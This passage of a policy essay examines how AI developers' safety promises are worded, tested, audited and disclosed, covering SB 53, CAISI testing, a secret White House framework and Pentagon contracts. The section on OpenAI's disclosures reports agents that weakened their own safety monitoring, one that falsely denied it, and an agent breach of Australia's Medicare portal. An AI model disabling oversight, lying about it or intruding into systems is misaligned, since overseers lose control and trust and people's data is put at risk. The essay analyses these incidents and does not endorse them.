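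Securities law gives companies that sell shares another reason to be vague. Investors can sue over a false statement, but courts often dismiss claims based on puffery, the legal term for language too general for anyone to rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp.* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a suit over a health insurer's general statements about its commitment to integrity and following the rules. By that reasoning, an AI developer takes less legal risk by saying "We take safety seriously" than by saying "We test every model for eight weeks."

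A company can be liable for even a vague statement if the statement misleads people and the company knows facts that contradict it. SB 53 also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that honestly misjudges a danger shouldn't be punished for describing it precisely. Lawyers may still prefer "aim to", because it can save the company the time of proving good faith.

Regulators can reduce the problem of vague promises by setting some of the wording themselves. If New York's regulator required every large developer to publish its biological test results on release day, a company could no longer protect itself by promising to publish them "in a timely manner". The duty would also be the same whether or not a company feared retaliation from the Pentagon.

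### Testing that only the government sees

A government laboratory can check things that outsiders cannot learn from a framework. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). According to JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, the companies provide models with safeguards reduced or removed, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

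For the biological testing promise, testing by CAISI may be better than a published summary. CAISI's testers can find out what the model can do, while readers of a system card mostly learn what the developer decided to report. But the public then has to trust the testers and may never hear about a bad result.

The White House was even more secretive about its framework for the voluntary 30-day reviews that Trump ordered on June 2. This framework is separate from the developers' own safety frameworks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials then decided to show the final text only to companies taking part in the process. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing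 AI models remains hidden* (2026).

People briefed on the text told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It calls for secure storage and detailed logs of who uses each model during the review. Those logs could help officials catch a leak or misuse, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone keeps them.

A developer that joins this process makes a private promise to the government under private rules. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objecting to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". If a company withdrew from the process or refused to submit a model, the public would have no published rules to judge it by.

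Developers have continued to make public promises alongside these private ones. On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits. Duball notes that officials announced no way to enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". In early December several of the same companies signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten broad commitments to responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories.

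These new pledges are evidence that developers have not become afraid to say anything about safety in public. They better fit the narrower claim that companies readily make promises that governments invite and nobody can easily test. The September pledge was politically safe, since the president was standing beside the executives who made it.

### Auditors and employees

An outside auditor could carry out the second and third steps for the public without revealing dangerous details. For example, it could examine the full biological test and publish only whether the developer ran it as promised.

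Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the September commitment does not define who may perform such audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could satisfy it with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would profit from stricter standards, but the objection is right. A developer could hire the firm that designed its safeguards, limit the audit to the parts that work well, and publish a favorable report.

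To check whether the surveillance ban is being followed, an auditor would need access to the Pentagon's classified records, which the developer can't grant. But an auditor could still read the contract and tell the public whether it contains the ban, without revealing anything about an operation.

Employees may know things that auditors never see. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), SB 53 requires developers to give staff who manage serious risks a yearly notice of their rights, and it entitles a whistleblower to monthly updates on the company's investigation. Whistleblowers can also sue a company that retaliates, as the law firm Steptoe noted, so they need not wait for the attorney general to act.

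These protections are most useful when a promise is clear. An engineer who knows the company skipped a promised test can report a specific violation. If the framework requires testing only "as appropriate", the engineer has to argue that the managers' judgment was unreasonable, which is a harder and riskier complaint. State law also doesn't authorize revealing classified information, so an engineer who sees the Pentagon break the surveillance ban must go through government channels, such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee.

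A warning can stay inside a company for months, as one did before the Hugging Face hack. In September *The New York Times* reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the hack and that the company had ignored them. According to Duball's summary, executives had asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. People outside OpenAI could have used the warning in the spring, but they couldn't read about it until after the hack.

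### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI published a lot of embarrassing information in 2026. By October 16 it had described 19 cases in which its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two more. In both, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one agent falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

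These disclosures came at least seven months after Hegseth's ultimatum, from a company with a classified Pentagon contract to protect. A company that had learned from Anthropic's treatment to avoid attention on safety probably would not have published them. They are some of the better evidence that the punishment did not stop developers from speaking about the dangers of their own models.

OpenAI's disclosures are weaker evidence that it would have reported the cases without pressure. California was investigating the company, and Hugging Face knew about the hack and could have disclosed it. Anthropic had also admitted to similar intrusions by its models, three of them by early August according to Forlini. A company that expects investigators to find an incident loses little by describing it first and gains some control over the account.

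The disclosures were also late. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June, so the public often learned of them months later. An October report could not help a customer deciding in July whether to give an OpenAI agent access to its computers.

The worst delay involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

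If OpenAI learned of the breach in June and waited, it withheld a warning from the victim. If it didn't notice until September, its monitoring had missed an intrusion into a government system for about three months. Either way, the people whose data the portal held depended on what one company knew and chose to report. A clear public promise to tell victims within, say, three days of discovering a breach would have let outsiders ask OpenAI when it discovered this one and judge its answer.

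California's reporting requirement might not have helped. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but the law as passed in 2025 defined such incidents mostly as events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a breach with minor direct effects may not have qualified. Even when an incident does qualify, the state's yearly public report contains only anonymized, combined information, so a reader could learn how many incidents developers had reported but not that one of them involved Medicare.

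### When the recipient is also the objector

A private promise usually depends on the recipient to enforce it. A bank that receives a private promise about testing wants the tests done and can demand the results. The Pentagon has no such interest in a surveillance ban, because the ban restrains the Pentagon itself, and it has little reason to report its own violations.

The developer is then the only other party to the contract, and it has a strong reason to stay quiet. Suppose an OpenAI engineer with a security clearance sees a military unit tracking Americans with purchased data. OpenAI could object or end the contract, but that would start the kind of dispute for which the government punished Anthropic. If OpenAI says nothing about the breach, its contract still contains the restriction, and it can still tell customers and staff so.

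Other parts of government can provide some check. Inspectors general can investigate, and members of Congress can demand contracts, as Warren did. A judge can order records released, though The Intercept's lawsuit produced a contract section with every word blacked out. These checks are slow, and they work better when an outsider already knows which promise to ask about.

The government has less of a conflict of interest over the testing promise, because it also wants to know whether a model could help make biological weapons. It can also enforce its view. The June export controls kept two Anthropic models off the market until the company had strengthened their security, and cost far more than any fine under SB 53 would.

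But the case also shows the danger of leaving all four steps to one government. If officials hold the test results, apply secret thresholds and decide the consequences, outsiders can't tell a justified restriction from a punishment. Fortune (2026) reported that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models fall under the June order. That agency belongs to the department that excluded Anthropic. Nothing suggests that the director has misused this power, but outsiders would struggle to detect misuse.

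A developer can reduce this dependence by giving its evidence to more than one recipient. The EU's AI Office, for example, already receives model reports from companies that sign the code, and it has no role in American military contracts. A single government can also separate the agency that receives safety reports from the one that can punish the people who make them. American pilots have reported safety problems confidentially to NASA since 1976, because they would be less candid with the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licenses.

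### What should stay secret

There are good reasons to keep some safety information from the public. A detailed biological test could show the people it is meant to stop which steps a model explains well. People could use a list of successful ways around a model's safeguards until the developer fixes the weaknesses. Exact thresholds for hacking ability could also reveal to a foreign intelligence service what American officials can and cannot detect.

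Confidentiality can also give the government better evidence. A company is more likely to hand over a model without safeguards, or to admit to a near miss, if its rivals and opponents in court won't see the result. If every test result became public immediately, developers might run fewer tests or easier ones.

These arguments justify hiding a test's contents much more than hiding its existence. A developer can disclose who tested a model, when they tested it, which broad dangers they tested for and whether it passed, without publishing the questions. SB 53 takes this approach by letting developers redact sensitive passages from published documents if they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

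The White House has not made that case for its own framework. Trump's order allows officials to classify the tests and thresholds but does not classify the framework itself. An official told Axios that unclassified status did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). In that remark, the official claimed a right to withhold the framework but named no harm from publishing it. In September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for its release (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026).

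The security argument for secrecy is weakest when applied to the wording of a usage restriction. The Pentagon has to hide which people it is watching and how, but an adversary gains almost nothing by learning that a contract forbids mass surveillance of Americans. Publishing the wording would let Americans know the limit exists and ask whether the Pentagon was respecting it.
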